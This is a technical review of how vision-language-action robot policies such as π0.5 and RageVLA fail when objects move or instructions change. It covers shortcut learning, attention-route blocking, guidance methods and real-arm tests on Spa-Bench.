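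In an experiment on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, researchers trained models on two groups of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. The models generally relied less on the shortcut when each group was more varied and the gap between the groups was smaller. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA model, dropped to zero on the swapped combinations. The dataset was more varied, but each viewpoint now identified a single task.

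On a real arm, they fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of two objects, each with its own instruction and recorded from a different camera viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%, although the new data contained neither of the swapped pairings. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%. The comparison includes no run with an equal amount of extra data from the original pairings, so some of the improvement may come from the larger dataset.

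Xing and colleagues also found that models stop using a shortcut before they learn the correct behaviour. This would explain SmolVLA's performance when objects could be anywhere in the workspace, since it no longer had a fixed position to memorise and hadn't yet learned to locate objects.

### New instructions for old scenes

Recording new layouts is expensive, so some researchers add instructions to existing recordings. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs the same camera image with several instructions that require different movements, so the image alone no longer predicts what the robot should do. For a recording of an arm putting corn in a pot, with a plate also in view, a vision-language model might propose putting the corn on the plate instead. Another model turns the proposal into a simple step, and a policy trained on simple steps supplies a short movement. This method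 generated about 500,000 such instructions with movements from 60,000 recordings.

The added instructions are far from perfect. Human judges accepted about 70% of a sample from a similar dataset for wheeled robots. The instructions still helped a real robot arm. With distracting objects on the table, it succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 19 for the same model without the added instructions. Without distracting objects, the counts were 35 and 32, so the gain came mainly where the robot needed the command to know what to do.

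With distracting objects present, the ordinary model put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials but never put it in the pot or on the cloth. This pattern suggests that the model tended to move toward the plate whatever the instruction said. The model trained with the added instructions succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with the plate, 8 with the pot and 2 with the cloth.

This method targets the scene shortcut. Glossop and colleagues didn't test it with shifted layouts, and Guo and colleagues' results show that a policy can depend on the instruction and still use it as a label for a stored movement.

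Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, train π0 and π0.5 on many paraphrases of each instruction. They combine this with a correction at run time, called residual affordance steering, which exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes:

corrected score = s(∅) + γ · (s(l) − s(∅)).

Here s(l) is the model's score for a movement given the instruction l, s(∅) is its score with an empty instruction, and γ is a number greater than 1. In Fang and colleagues' version of Bayes' rule, the formula raises the factor for the instruction to the power γ and leaves the factor for the scene unchanged.

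On reworded instructions for LIBERO's Goal suite, the combined method raised π0's average success from 45% to 66% and π0.5's from 76% to 79%. π0 reached 67% when trained on paraphrases alone, so the run-time correction added nothing there. Both versions of π0.5 succeeded in only about 30% of episodes when the instruction described an object indirectly, for example by calling a wine bottle a sealed container for "grape-based drinks".

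Zhan and colleagues' results with an empty instruction are harder to reconcile with the method's purpose. π0's success rose from 25% to 70%, and π0.5's from 50% to 70%. Without an instruction, a policy can identify the task only from the scene, so these gains are not evidence of visual grounding. Zhan and colleagues also warn that their policy may hesitate when told to "do something", yet π0's success with that kind of instruction rose from 26% to 65%. They did not test the policies with the objects moved.

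### Demonstrations moved to new layouts

Singh and Kanjilal did vary the layouts, and their system, RageVLA, does much better than SmolVLA did in the Naver Labs experiments. They start from LIBERO's human demonstrations and compute new ones. Each demonstration consists of phases, such as approaching the ketchup or placing it in the basket, and each phase has one object that the arm acts on. When that object moves, the gripper's path moves with it:

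T′(gripper, t) = T′(object) · T(object)⁻¹ · T(gripper, t).

T is a pose (position and orientation) written as a matrix, the prime marks the new layout, and t is the time step. T(object)⁻¹ converts the gripper's original pose into a pose relative to the object, and T′(object) places this relative pose at the object's new location. If the ketchup moves 20 cm left without turning, the path for that phase also moves 20 cm left. If the ketchup also turns, the path turns around it. The software joins the phases with interpolated movements, runs the sequence in the simulator, and keeps it only if the task succeeds.

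In about 70% of attempts, the software placed fixtures anywhere on the table and objects anywhere within the arm's reach. The other attempts used smaller shifts. Tasks with phrases like "next to the plate" always used smaller shifts, so that the instruction stayed true. Singh and Kanjilal also transferred tasks to other rooms and table surfaces and added 20 paraphrases of each instruction. The final training set has 132,610 demonstrations for 130 tasks.

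RageVLA also gives its policy an explicit list of objects. A detector trained on labels from the simulator supplies each object's class, position and orientation, with a median position error below 3 mm. Another component describes what is under the wrist camera and how far away it is. The policy also receives one list of numbers that summarises the whole image and another for the instruction. In principle, it can therefore match the word "ketchup" to the ketchup entry and go to the listed coordinates, which is much easier than finding the bottle in raw pixels.

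The table shows RageVLA's success rates in per cent, with π0.5 for comparison. The π0.5 figures for the position swap come from the leaderboard, and those for the task test come from the unofficial rerun with the new instruction.

| Suite | RageVLA, unchanged | RageVLA, position swap | π0.5, position swap | RageVLA, task test | π0.5, task test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96 | 53 | 20 | 51 | 53 |
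| Long | 95 | 51 | 8 | 42 | 18 |
| Object | 98 | 94 | 17 | 96 | 10 |
| Goal | 96 | 36 | 38 | 20 | 22 |

RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, a small fraction of π0.5's, but scores far higher on the Object suite. On the position swap, it also clearly beats π0.5 on Spatial and Long. On Goal, it does no better than π0.5 on either test, even though it trained on rearranged versions of the Goal tasks. A version with an action model three times as large scored about the same overall, which Singh and Kanjilal take as a sign that the inputs and data limit the scores.

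RageVLA also performed better than π0.5 on the Object suite when the target was moved far from its original position. π0.5 fails in most episodes once that distance reaches 21 cm. RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when the target was moved 28 cm along one axis of the table, and in 49.5% when it was moved the same distance along the other.

### False positions with the right images

High scores on new layouts don't show what the policy bases its movements on, so Singh and Kanjilal changed its inputs during the test. In the shuffle test, every object on the list keeps its class but gets the position and orientation of the next object, while the camera images stay correct. In other tests, Singh and Kanjilal removed the object list or the wrist description. The table shows success rates in per cent on the Object suite, each from 200 episodes.

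| Inputs | Original layout | Position swap |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Shuffled positions | 21.5 | 3 |
| No object list | 96.5 | 69 |
| No wrist description | 94 | 78 |

RageVLA's success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when the list gave false positions. A policy that replayed a memorised movement would have ignored the list and kept succeeding in the original layout, so the list influences where RageVLA moves the arm. This is stronger evidence than a success rate alone because the researchers changed only the list and kept the images the same.

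Singh and Kanjilal go further and say that the policy computes its actions from the object list and doesn't recall them. But in the original layout, it succeeded just as often without the list. They suggest that the image summary and the wrist description then provide the location. That's plausible, especially as training sometimes left out an input. The policy also succeeded 69% of the time without the list after a position swap, so it can often find a moved object without it. But its success rate without the list was 27.5 points higher in the original layout than after a swap, so the test doesn't rule out some recall in the original layout.

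### A program for each task

Explicit positions can also help a system with no trained policy. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs from ready-made functions that detect objects, plan grasps and move the arm. When a run fails, the language model gets a record of every function call, with images, and revises the program. On LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, the programs succeeded in 72% of episodes on three suites with Claude Opus 4.6, and in 99% on all four suites with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

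The language model debugged each program on 15 start states of the changed task before Lu and colleagues tested it on 50 others, whereas RageVLA had no such practice. If those states differ as little as LIBERO's own do, a program with fixed coordinates for the new layout could also score well. In a stricter test, the language model had notes from 90 other LIBERO tasks but could not debug its programs. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on the Long suite in this test was 23% after position changes and 38% after task changes. Performance depends heavily on the language model, and the two best models cost $12 to $18 per task on the Goal suite's position test.

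One task shows a limit of RageVLA's method. The arm has to push a plate to the stove, but in the new layout a bowl and a box are in the way. The program from Claude Opus 5.5 pushes both aside first and succeeds in 84% of episodes, and one from GPT-6 Astra lifts the plate over them and succeeds in 62%. RageVLA's training data can't include such solutions, because its software reuses the old path around each object and discards attempts where that path no longer works. This may be one reason for RageVLA's low scores on the Goal suite.

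### Why the results disagree

The results for SmolVLA and RageVLA seem to contradict each other, since both models trained on widely varied layouts. The most obvious difference is RageVLA's object list. SmolVLA and π0.5 had to learn how pixels relate to positions on the table from the demonstrations alone, while RageVLA's detector learned this separately from exact labels. The shuffle test and the success of ASPIRE's programs both suggest that explicit positions matter. But RageVLA still scored 69% without the list, compared with 19.5% for π0.5 on the same swapped layouts, which suggests that explicit positions aren't the only reason for its success.

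The amount of training also differs greatly. RageVLA was trained for 23 passes over 2.79 million samples, or about 64 million in total, roughly 17 times as many as the Naver Labs policies were trained on. The tests were not equally hard either. Singh and Kanjilal report no success rates for layouts in which every object can stand anywhere, the condition where SmolVLA and π0.5 did worst.

Varied data can also help without an object list. π0.5 sometimes reaches moved objects when π0 does not, even though both had the same LIBERO fine-tuning. The third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment also helped an unmodified π0.

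Singh and Kanjilal acknowledge that they didn't measure the effects of the data and the object list separately. Fine-tuning all of π0.5 on the 132,610 rearranged demonstrations, and training RageVLA on LIBERO's original ones, would help to separate the two effects. The existing results come from a single training run, which the system's own developers evaluated in simulation. The detector recognises only LIBERO's objects and learned from labels that a simulator provides automatically, so training it for a real robot would require another source of labels.

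## Is visual grounding lost or overridden?

Most VLA models have no detector like RageVLA's and must learn to locate objects from pixels. When one reaches for the place where an object used to be, there are three possible explanations. The model may no longer be able to find the named object in the image. It may find the object but not use its location to choose a movement. Or it may use the location, but a memorised link between the instruction and a place may have a stronger effect on the movement.

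The arm does the same thing in all three cases, so they can't be distinguished by success rate, but they need different remedies. A model that can't find the object needs better vision or different training. If the model's visual grounding is being overridden, weakening the competing influence might be enough.

### A smaller model and a coarser image

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that visual grounding is lost. Robots have to react quickly on limited hardware, so developers start from small vision-language models and feed them small images. The paper measures the resulting loss by making a vision-language model, InternVL-3.5, more like a robot policy one step at a time and giving it three question-answering tests after each step. EmbSpatial covers spatial relations, RefSpatial asks for the coordinates of a described object or place,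 and EgoPlan-Bench2 covers planning everyday tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Version of the model | EmbSpatial | RefSpatial | EgoPlan-Bench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 74.96 | 27.50 | 40.80 |
| 4 billion parameters | 72.08 | 23.00 | 36.83 |
| 2 billion parameters | 60.19 | 6.00 | 33.38 |
| 2 billion, after training on vision-language and robot data | 57.47 | 29.50 | 31.95 |
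| The same, with a single 224-pixel image | 52.42 | 7.50 | 31.95 |

Shrinking the model from 8 to 2 billion parameters cut the RefSpatial score from 27.5% to 6.0%. Training on mixed data raised it to 29.5%, but switching to a single image of 224 by 224 pixels then cut it to 7.5%. Such models normally receive up to six tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, which is up to 24 times as many pixels.

The researchers infer that fine-tuning then starts from a damaged representation of the scene, so the policy learns to rely on the arm's posture and memorised movements instead. They didn't measure this last step. The table includes none of the robot policies from their behavioural tests, and π0.5 is built on a different vision-language model, PaliGemma.

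RefSpatial is also a questionable measure of whether a model can find things. GPT-4o scored 8.78% on it and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.69%, barely above the smallest InternVL-3.5, although GPT-4o scored 71.92% on EmbSpatial. A low RefSpatial score may therefore mean that a model has had little training in giving coordinates. The rise from 6.0% to 29.5% is ambiguous for the same reason, especially because the researchers matched the wording of the questions to the training format for their own models but not for the original InternVL-3.5.

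The last row has two more problems. The researchers seem to have given small images to a model trained on larger ones, whereas a robot policy trains on small images and can adapt to them. The planning scores in the last two rows are also identical, both in total and in all four test categories. Different images would almost certainly have changed a few answers, so the planning column is not evidence about the effect of resolution.

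The experiment makes it plausible that a compact model is worse at pointing to things. Tests of the policies themselves would be needed to show whether that is why the arm goes to the wrong place.

### Where the object's name directs attention

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the policies with objects moved. The networks in question are transformers, which divide their input into tokens. A token can be a patch of an image, a piece of a word or one step of the planned movement. At each layer, every token gathers information from other tokens, roughly according to

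update of token i = Σ a(i, j) · (information from token j),

where the sum runs over j and the attention weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. A large weight means that token i takes a lot from token j.

They measured the attention weights from the tokens of an object's name to the patches of the fixed camera's image, which π0.5 divides into 256 patches. In the original scene, none of π0.5's attention from "wine bottle" fell on the empty spot where the bottle would later stand. After they moved the bottle there, 30% did. Attention shifted similarly in PaliGemma, the starting point for π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST.

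Across nine objects, π0.5 gave the image patches showing the moved object 6.4 times the average attention when the instruction named that object, but only 1.3 times when it named a different one, so the object didn't draw attention just by being conspicuous. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0-FAST and π0 gave the moved object's patches between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average when the instruction named it.

After general robot training but before training on LIBERO, π0.5 still had the pattern, while π0 and π0-FAST had already lost it. This is consistent with π0.5's advantage over π0 in the position swap. It also counts against the idea that any compact model with a coarse image must lose its visual grounding, although LIBERO's few groceries probably require less detail than a cluttered room.

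Attention weights show where information could have come from, but later layers may not use that information. In π0.5, the name identified the moved object, but the arm still usually went to the object's old location. This result fits both the second and third explanations.

### Blocking one route at a time

To decide between them, Zhang and colleagues separated the two routes by which an instruction can influence π0.5's movements. On the image route, information from the instruction passes through the image tokens to the action tokens, which become the movement. On the direct route, it passes straight to the action tokens. The researchers could block either route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction.

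If the policy doesn't use the visual information that the object's name picks out, blocking the image route should make no difference. If it does use that information, blocking the image route should make the arm reach moved objects less often. If the direct route interferes with visual grounding, blocking the direct route should make the arm reach them more often.

The test used the same five position-swap tasks as the earlier comparison of shortcuts, with 200 episodes per condition. The reach figures use the stricter of the two counts.

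| Model | Blocked route | Reached moved object | Went to old place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5 | Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5 | Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0 | Image | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0 | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |

(Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because the success check includes the two tasks that the strict count leaves out.)

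For π0.5, the results match the third explanation. Blocking the image route removed all 29 reaches, and blocking the direct route more than doubled the number. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave 35 reaches with no block, none with the image route blocked and 71 with the direct route blocked.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. In the larger run, it reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes without the image route. Either route is usually enough when the object is where it was in training, because both lead to the same spot.

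Zhang and colleagues also changed what the direct route carried. In the orange-juice task, they let the action tokens read the instruction for a second object while the image tokens read the original one. The arm went to the second object's training position in 16 of 50 episodes, but never went there when the action tokens read the original instruction or none. In the alphabet-soup task, the arm went to the soup's training position in 29 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read the soup instruction, compared with 9 when they read another instruction or nothing. This result is more specific than the blocking result because it links particular words to particular places. But it covers only two tasks, and in each, only one of the two instructions had this effect.

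With both routes blocked, the instruction can't affect the movement, but the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 episodes and to the suite's other target place in another 74. So π0.5 headed for one of two familiar places in 160 episodes without using the instruction. The direct route adds to this tendency, but the scene alone can trigger it, so blocking the route can't remove it.

In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches on the strict count. With the image route blocked, there were 22 completions because the arm went more often to the other familiar place, where the requested object happened to be in two of the tasks. The image route seems to carry much of π0's shortcut, since blocking it cut visits to the old place from 197 to 126, while blocking the direct route changed nothing. The routes therefore don't serve the same functions in every model.

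A further measurement suggests why π0 behaves differently. When the researchers replaced only the object's name in the instruction, π0.5's image tokens changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much on patches showing the requested object as on patches showing neither named object. In π0, they changed less than half as much on the requested object as elsewhere. The name affects π0's image tokens, but the changes aren't concentrated on the requested object, which fits the first explanation, that visual grounding is lost.

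### Strengthening one route and removing the other

If π0.5 already has a signal towards the moved object, it should be possible to amplify it without any training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method they call pathway-separated guidance. In flow matching, the instruction can influence the movement only through v, the direction of change that the network predicts at each step. Computing v with and without a route therefore gives that route's contribution:

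v_g = v − v(image tokens cannot read the object names),

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot read the instruction).

The guided policy then uses

v + a · v_g − b · v_d

in place of v, with a = 5 and b = 1. The first added term amplifies the contribution of visual grounding, and the second subtracts that of the direct route. Opening and closing the gripper follow the original prediction. The method needs no object coordinates, but the extra computation raises the time for each chunk of movement from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds.

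On the Object suite after the position swap, the method raised reach from 22.0% to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Some of the swap episodes had also been used to choose a and b. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a start state with those, the method still roughly doubled success, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

Both terms affect how often the policy reaches the object. In a smaller test of 200 episodes, the unmodified policy reached it 42 times. Amplifying the grounding term alone raised this to 89, removing the direct term alone raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105. Subtracting the grounding term instead of adding it cut reaches on three tasks from 18 to 2 out of 60, so the term carries the signal that brings the arm to the moved object.

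The gains vary widely by object. π0.5 reached the moved milk in 0 of 50 episodes without guidance and in 46 with it. Guidance did not help with the BBQ sauce, because the words "BBQ sauce" drew less attention to the bottle than another object's name did, which left no useful signal to amplify. Guidance also barely helped π0, which reached the object in 6 of 500 episodes and completed no task. Visual grounding can thus be lost in one model and overridden in another, and in π0.5 which of these happens depends on the object.

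Guidance did not fully solve the problem in a test with larger displacements. The researchers moved targets in the Goal suite by more than 30 cm and compared three versions of π0.5. In the third, they replaced the grounding term with a push towards the object's true position, taken from the simulator.

| Version of π0.5 | Reach (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24 | 6 |
| With guidance | 50 | 13 |
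| With a push towards the true position | 81 | 18 |

With the true direction, the arm reaches the object in most episodes, but the policy still completes fewer than one task in five. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy that fails after relocation may still have the necessary skills. That seems right for the milk, but at these distances something also goes wrong after the first reach, perhaps in the grasp or on the path to the destination.

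### Why a stronger instruction can backfire

Before this work, Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler form of guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, as the run-time correction from Zhan and colleagues does:

v + w · (v − v(no instruction)).

The idea makes sense if the problem is that the policy's actions depend too little on the instruction. But the difference includes the effects of both routes, so a single weight w can't strengthen one while weakening the other.

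Take a made-up case with positions along one line, where positive numbers point to the moved object and negative numbers to its old place. Suppose that the image route contributes +2, the direct route −3, and the scene nothing. The total is −1 and the arm goes to the old place. With w = 1.5, guidance on the whole instruction turns this into −1 + 1.5 · (−1) = −2.5, a stronger pull in the wrong direction. Separate guidance, even with a and b both at 1, gives −1 + 2 + 3 = +4. (The example assumes that the contributions simply add up, which is only roughly true inside a real network.)

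Zhang and colleagues found such a case with the alphabet soup. Guidance on the whole instruction lowered reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other episodes ended at the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. The table compares the two methods' success rates, in per cent, on the same π0.5 model. The row for new requests averages the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, and the LIBERO-CF row averages three of that benchmark's subsets.

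| Test | π0.5 | With whole-instruction guidance | With pathway-separated guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Position swap, Object | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Position swap, Goal | 33.2 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Position swap, Spatial | 45.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| New request, same scene | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus layout | 85.8 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| LIBERO-CF | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |

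Whole-instruction guidance performs worst when the instruction stays the same and the objects move. It does about as well as separate guidance on LIBERO-CF, where many requests have no memorised place for the stronger instruction to trigger. Separate guidance lowers success by about 3 points on the mild layout changes in LIBERO-Plus.

One result in the same comparison suggests that amplifying the whole instruction isn't always harmful. Zhan and colleagues' version of π0.5, which amplifies the whole instruction after retraining on paraphrases, succeeded in 54.8% of swapped Object episodes, more than pathway-separated guidance did. Training on many wordings may have weakened the association between one fixed sentence and one place, leaving less of a shortcut to amplify. This is a guess, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the retraining from that of the guidance.

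### Decoding the requested object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to request a different object in the same LIBERO scene and trained linear classifiers to identify the requested object from the policy's internal state. The classifiers were almost perfect for both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. But with π0.5, the arm headed for the scene's original target in 86.5% of episodes and for the requested object in 13.0%. For GR00T-N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%.

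The decoding result is limited evidence of visual grounding because the classifiers used the instruction's tokens, where some trace of the word "butter" is to be expected. Decoding which object the instruction names also does not show that the policy represents where that object is. The experiment rules out that the policy loses the request itself, but it leaves all three explanations of the wrong reach open. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection.

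A second analysis tells us more about what fine-tuning does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues recorded the instruction tokens for 60 combinations of ten scenes and six requests and broke the recordings down into 12 components. For each one they asked how much of its variation the scene explains beyond what the requested object already explains:

U(scene) = R²(scene and object) − R²(object).

R² is the share of variation that a simple statistical model accounts for, and U(object) is calculated the same way as U(scene), with scene and object swapped. After fine-tuning, U(scene) had risen and U(object) had fallen for all 12 components in every analysed layer from the second onwards. In π0.5 the instruction tokens can attend to the image, so fine-tuning evidently added information to them about which scene it is. One would expect this if the policy learned to identify the task from the scene, though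 the researchers claim no causal link.

They also measured how much the instruction tokens contribute to the action tokens through attention. On LIBERO the share was 26% to 28% for π0.5 and 18% to 23% for GR00T-N1.7, which they call weak. A quarter seems like a lot for one short sentence alongside hundreds of image patches. The share also doesn't show whether the contribution helps or hurts. In the blocking experiment, the part of the instruction that the action tokens read directly tended to send π0.5's arm to the wrong place, so a larger share would not necessarily help.

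The findings seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues on two points. One concerns an attention map in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce when the request changed to BBQ sauce, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that the model attends to the requested object. But they also found weak attention for BBQ sauce, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. A single example with that bottle is little evidence about the soup or the butter.

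The other point is harder to settle. In the Task-paired test, π0.5 went to the scene's original target in only 18% of episodes, but Zhang and colleagues had chosen scenes where that target differs from the requested object's place in training. In the full set of scenes, the two places often coincide. With a rough adjustment for this, the share of episodes at the original target would be a little above half, still well short of 86.5%. The rest of the gap might come from differences in how the copies of π0.5 were fine-tuned.

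### Blocking routes when nothing has moved

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked similar routes in π0.5 and OpenVLA but left the LIBERO scenes unchanged. The table gives success rates as percentages, each from 200 episodes.

| Model | Blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | Action tokens reading text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
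| π0.5 | Exchange between images and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action tokens reading text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On three suites, π0.5 does just as well without the direct route, which agrees with the 199 of 200 reaches above. The direct route's harmful effect appears only once an object has moved, so this table doesn't show it. Blocking a route shows whether the policy needs it in the scenes tested, and the result can change with the layout. It also changes with the task, since blocking the direct route lowers success on the Long suite to 39.0%.

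In the Long column, π0.5 never succeeded when images and text were cut off from each other, but it succeeded in 71.5% of episodes when Shi and colleagues also hid the text from the action tokens. The tasks therefore can't be impossible without the exchange between images and text. More likely, the blocking itself caused the failures, because text tokens that lack image information are unlike anything the action tokens received in training, and using them disrupts the policy. Shi and colleagues caution against equating failures under blocking with failures that occur naturally.

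For the same reason, the two results from Zhang and colleagues' experiment aren't equally strong evidence. Damage from the block could partly explain the fall from 29 reaches to none, although the fall also occurred when they hid only the requested object's name from the image tokens. Damage is a less plausible explanation for the rise from 29 to 64, because random damage would rarely make a policy better at finding objects in new places.

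Whether a model has the two routes depends on its architecture. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens never have access to the instruction. Any matching of words to objects must happen in the text tokens or later. Hiding the text from the action tokens therefore removes both visual grounding and the shortcut, and success falls to zero on every suite. Current pathway-separated guidance has no image route to amplify in such a model.

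Shi and colleagues also followed π0.5's attention during the Long tasks. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot as the episode went on. They interpret such shifts as a sign of visual grounding. But in a fixed layout, a policy that had memorised where to be at each stage might produce the same pattern.

### Copying information from one run to another

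Blocking shows what a policy needs. To find out what is enough to steer it, researchers can use activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another. Zhang and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Swann and colleagues did this with π0.5. Copying the image tokens from a run with a different instruction could send the arm to that instruction's target. Image tokens can therefore hold enough information about the target to redirect a reach, which supports the account of the image route. Swann and colleagues also found information about the target's location in later text tokens.

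In a broader intervention, Chen and colleagues replaced everything that π0.5's action head reads from the images and instruction with the corresponding state from another task, and the arm went for that task's object. This shows that the swapped state encodes the choice of task. But if the other object is in its usual place, the copied state could contain either a location found in the image or a memorised one, and the arm would go to the same spot either way.

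Other groups search the internal state for features, which are patterns of activity that each represent one thing, such as an object or a phase of a movement. According to Jiang, Cao and colleagues, a study by Grant and colleagues combined this search with decoding and with copying state between runs. It found that the type of instruction was easy to decode from π0.5 even though changing the instruction had little effect on what the arm did. A more direct test would be to copy state between runs where the object is in its old place and runs where it has been moved, because the memorised and visible locations would differ once the object moved.

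## Do the failures occur on real robots?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and may not carry over to real robots. Developers pretrain models like π0.5 largely on photographs and recordings of physical robots, so simulated images differ from most of the training data. A policy might therefore fall back on memorised places in a simulator but look for the object on a real table. Several groups have tested VLA models on physical arms, but the largest controlled test varies how the instruction describes the target rather than how far the target has moved.

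### Six kinds of spatial description

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) fine-tuned VLA models on 1,200 human demonstrations with the SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm. The demonstrations cover six tasks, with 200 for each. All six tasks use the same table, bowl and basic pick-and-place movement. They differ in how the instruction determines which object to move or where to put it.

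| Task | Example instruction | A pairing withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| Object state | "Place the closed white cup in the bowl" | "Upside-down" with the white cup |
| Relative size | "Place the smallest object in the bowl" | The juggling ball as the smallest object |
| Reference to another object | "Place the pencil sharpener furthest from the yellow pen in the bowl" | "Closest" with the crushed soda can |
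| Relational placement | "Place the green pen to the left of the red block" | Any direction word with this pen and block |
| Ordinal position | "Place the third object from the left in the bowl" | The toy aeroplane as the first of two objects |
| Counting | "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl" | Going from two objects to three |

In the white cup example, the policy is trained on instructions about upside-down objects, including a striped cup. The training data also shows a person picking up an upside-down white cup, but with the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl", which doesn't mention that the cup is upside down. The phrase "upside-down white cup" never appears in training. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand on the table, and the instruction refers to the upside-down one. The word, the cup and the movement are all familiar, so a failure is hard to attribute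 to any one of them. Emukpere and colleagues similarly withheld pairings of objects and regions in simulation, but here a combination of words is withheld.

Three policies each completed the full set of 900 trials: π0.5, MolmoAct2, and a version of GR00T-N1.7 whose language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning. For each task, a policy had 20 trials on familiar pairings and 50 on withheld ones. Tien-Smith and colleagues repeated the trial in 20 of the 50 withheld scenes with a direct instruction. For example, they asked for "the crushed Coke can" instead of the crushed soda can closest to the toy aeroplane.

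Each cell below gives the success rates in per cent on familiar pairings, on withheld pairings and with direct instructions, in that order.

| Task | GR00T-N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object state | 85 / 34 / 95 | 80 / 36 / 90 | 90 / 76 / 100 |
| Relative size | 85 / 58 / 95 | 95 / 54 / 100 | 85 / 64 / 100 |
| Reference to another object | 60 / 54 / 60 | 80 / 36 / 65 | 75 / 68 / 85 |
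| Relational placement | 70 / 78 / 85 | 65 / 72 / 90 | 80 / 50 / 85 |
| Ordinal position | 45 / 42 / 95 | 35 / 46 / 100 | 50 / 54 / 85 |
| Counting | 60 / 0 / 60 | 55 / 0 / 55 | 60 / 0 / 80 |
| All tasks | 67.5 / 44.3 / 81.7 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 83.3 | 73.3 / 52.0 / 89.2 |

All three policies did worse on withheld pairings, but they still scored 40.7% to 52.0%, far above the near-zero scores that most models get on LIBERO's Object suite after a position swap. The tests differ, though, because a position swap moves the object but keeps a familiar instruction, while Spa-Bench gives the policy a new combination of words. Spa-Bench also doesn't move targets by controlled distances, so it can't show whether these policies would find a cup 20 cm from its usual place.

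### The same scene with a plainer request

When given direct instructions, the policies could usually reach, grasp and carry the object, but they didn't reliably use a spatial description to choose what to do. In the 120 scenes tested with both kinds of instruction, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 41.7% of trials with the spatial instruction and 81.7% with the direct one. The rates were 45.0% and 83.3% for π0.5, and 60.8% and 89.2% for MolmoAct2.

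One objection is that the policies had been trained on the direct instructions but not on the spatial instructions for withheld pairings. Tien-Smith and colleagues also reworded both kinds of instruction in 60 of the scenes, which largely answers this objection. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Spatial, original wording | Spatial, reworded | Direct, original wording | Direct, reworded |
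|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| π0.5 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

All three policies did much better with reworded direct instructions than with spatial instructions in either wording, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain most of the gap. Rewording the spatial instructions reduced each policy's successes by between 4 and 9 out of 60. These drops are too small to establish an effect for any single policy, though all three policies did worse.

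A second, stronger objection is that some of the direct instructions may be easier to satisfy. "Move a white cup into the bowl" fits either of two white cups, and in training the direct version of the pen task was to place the pen "next to" the block, on any side. If the researchers counted either cup or any side as a success, part of the improvement on those two tasks comes from an easier goal. Tien-Smith and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the two kinds of instruction differ in more than the spatial concept.

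The objection doesn't apply to relative size or ordinal position, where the direct instruction names one particular object. On ordinal position, π0.5 succeeded in all 20 direct trials but in only 46% of the trials that identified the object by its place in the row. It could evidently find the named object on a real table, which is better than its position-swap scores in simulation might suggest, although it was trained on many more varied scenes than LIBERO provides.

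### Where the loss comes from

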